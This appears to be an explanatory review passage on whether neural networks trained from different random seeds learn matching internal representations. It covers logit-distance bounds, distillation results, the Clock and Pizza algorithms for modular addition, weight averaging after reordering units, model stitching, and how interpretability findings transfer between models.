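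KL divergence can limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some floor τ:

d² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × KL divergence

This limit is too loose to be useful for most models. If the smallest probability is 10⁻¹⁰, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 21 trillion, so the divergence must be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats to guarantee that d² is at most 1. Nielsen and colleagues also show that no proof could improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors. The limits on disagreement derived earlier from low loss apply to probabilities, so they guarantee almost nothing about representations, even for models very close to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

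Nielsen and colleagues studied distillation by training image classifiers as teachers and then training students to copy them, minimizing either the KL divergence or the squared logit distance. In one experiment, the teachers learned to recognize 33 kinds of bird and visible attributes such as crest color. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from each network's final representation. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

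| Network | Accuracy on bird type | Accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logits | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL-trained student was slightly more accurate than its teacher but had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes, so anyone who studied only the teacher would have been badly wrong about what the student represented.

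The logit-trained students also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, which complicates the comparison because they may simply have copied the teacher better overall. Matching every logit can also mean copying noise, because a teacher's ranking of very unlikely labels may be meaningless. These were image models of modest size, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also note that networks trained on log loss often have more linear similarity than the theory can guarantee, so something else in training may be increasing it.

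### One function with many hidden representations

None of these theorems applies to layers before the last. Extending them to those layers would be difficult because even deep linear networks that compute the same function can have different hidden representations, as Ziyin and Chuang's example showed.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal set of weights for a linear network with one hidden layer and shows that the hidden representation can take almost any form. In one task, a network had to report where each item belonged in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly while arranging the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The similarities between these representations reflect the elephant and reveal nothing about the hierarchy.

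Some optimal solutions are much more constrained. If the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible, the hidden representation is unique up to rotation and reflection, so the similarities between items depend only on the data. The same is true of solutions that minimize the combined size of the hidden activations and outgoing weights. In the hierarchy task, the second kind of solution gave more similar representations to items that were closer together in the hierarchy.

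Two networks with different seeds will therefore have matching hidden representations if something in training favors these small solutions. Braun and colleagues show that requiring robustness to noise in the weights is enough, while requiring good generalization or robustness to noisy inputs is not. Smaller, more balanced weights are more robust to this noise. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit must multiply its input by 4. The weights could be 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. For an input of 1, adding independent noise with a small variance s² to both weights gives the output a variance of about (1² + 4²)s² = 17s² in the first case and (2² + 2²)s² = 8s² in the second.

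Favoring small weights doesn't always produce a match. In Ziyin and Chuang's theory, weight decay can destroy it. Their match extends across networks of different depths, though, whereas Braun and colleagues compare solutions with a single hidden layer. In both theories, the match depends on which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers often study networks trained on this task because the networks are small enough to analyze in detail. In an early analysis, researchers concluded that these networks learn a method now called the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use another method, the Pizza algorithm.

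Both begin by placing numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two positions, which lies in the direction of 210°. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the same line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 4 and 10 because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the center. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings between the numbers, since a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

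Both algorithms can answer every question correctly, so outputs alone may not reveal which one a network uses. The networks also switched sharply between algorithms as researchers varied their width and attention strength. Matching outputs from a narrow network and a wide one are therefore weak evidence that they work in the same way.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks differ less than they appear to. It describes both as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. In a Pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, one group of neurons responded to numbers about 4 apart. Each group narrows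 down the answer in a different way, and together they identify it. Clock networks showed the same pattern.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Clock and Pizza networks both have groups of neurons that respond to evenly spaced numbers, but they combine their two inputs differently.

### Units and layers that correspond across seeds

Training often produces similar parts, even though identical outputs don't require them. One test is to average two networks' weights. This normally fails because the hidden units are in different orders. Suppose two networks compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the incoming weights are 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other. Averaging makes both incoming weights zero, so the resulting network always outputs zero. If the second network's units are swapped first, the averaged network computes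 |x| exactly.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced ways to find the best reordering of units in real networks. After reordering, the loss barely rose along the straight line between the weights of two sufficiently wide ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10. Narrower networks matched less well. This is some of the best evidence that width makes networks more alike inside, since averaging weights would usually ruin a network if the paired units had different roles.

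Individual neurons in language models match less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five models trained from different random seeds and found that only about 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. The remaining neurons could still carry the same information in different combinations. If one model has separate neurons for two independent features and another has neurons for their sum and difference, no neuron in one has a correlation above 0.71 with a neuron in the other, yet the two representations are linearly equivalent.

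Model stitching tests whole layers by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, often a linear one, and checking whether the combined network still works. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites experiments in which stitching worked at early and middle layers but failed at late ones. A linear stitch at the last layer always works if two models have identical outputs and meet the diversity condition, so failure there probably reflects differences in their outputs.

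Two networks can be stitched together successfully even if their representations have different structures. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, a linear stitch between two optimal solutions can always succeed on the training data. It can compute the first network's output and convert it into hidden activations that the second network's last layer maps to the correct output. You could therefore stitch the elephant network to one whose representation reflects the hierarchy and lose no accuracy.

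Similar representations don't imply similar outputs either. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models and found an average CKA of 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. The study also trained linear classifiers to predict from one model's activations whether its answer was correct. They were 66% accurate when applied to another model, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions these classifiers relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. A classifier can therefore find information in a representation that the model hardly uses.

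### Applying an interpretability finding to another seed

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's final representation that separates true statements from false ones. The same direction would almost certainly fail in a model trained with another seed, because the two models' coordinates are unrelated and two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. The researcher would instead need to fit a new linear classifier to the second model. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that the new classifier will work about as well as the first if the logit distance between the models is small enough. Equal accuracy, equal loss or a low KL divergence wouldn't justify the same confidence.

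No comparable theorem exists for earlier layers, so a finding about one in the first network is a hypothesis to test in the second. More specific findings are less likely to carry over. Most individual neurons may have no close counterpart in the second network. Findings about what information a layer contains, and abstract descriptions of an algorithm, are more likely to carry over. Even then, the researcher needs to intervene on the second network to check that it uses the same information or algorithm as the first.

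Testing several seeds gives a rough idea of how general a finding is. A finding that holds in all ten networks tested could still fail in about a quarter of training runs, because a mechanism that appears in 74% of runs has a 5% chance of appearing in ten out of ten. If it holds in 30 out of 30, it could still fail in about a tenth of runs. These estimates apply only to networks of the same size trained with the same procedure. Wider networks seem to match one another better, but a finding from a small network may not hold in a large one, since the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition can change with width.
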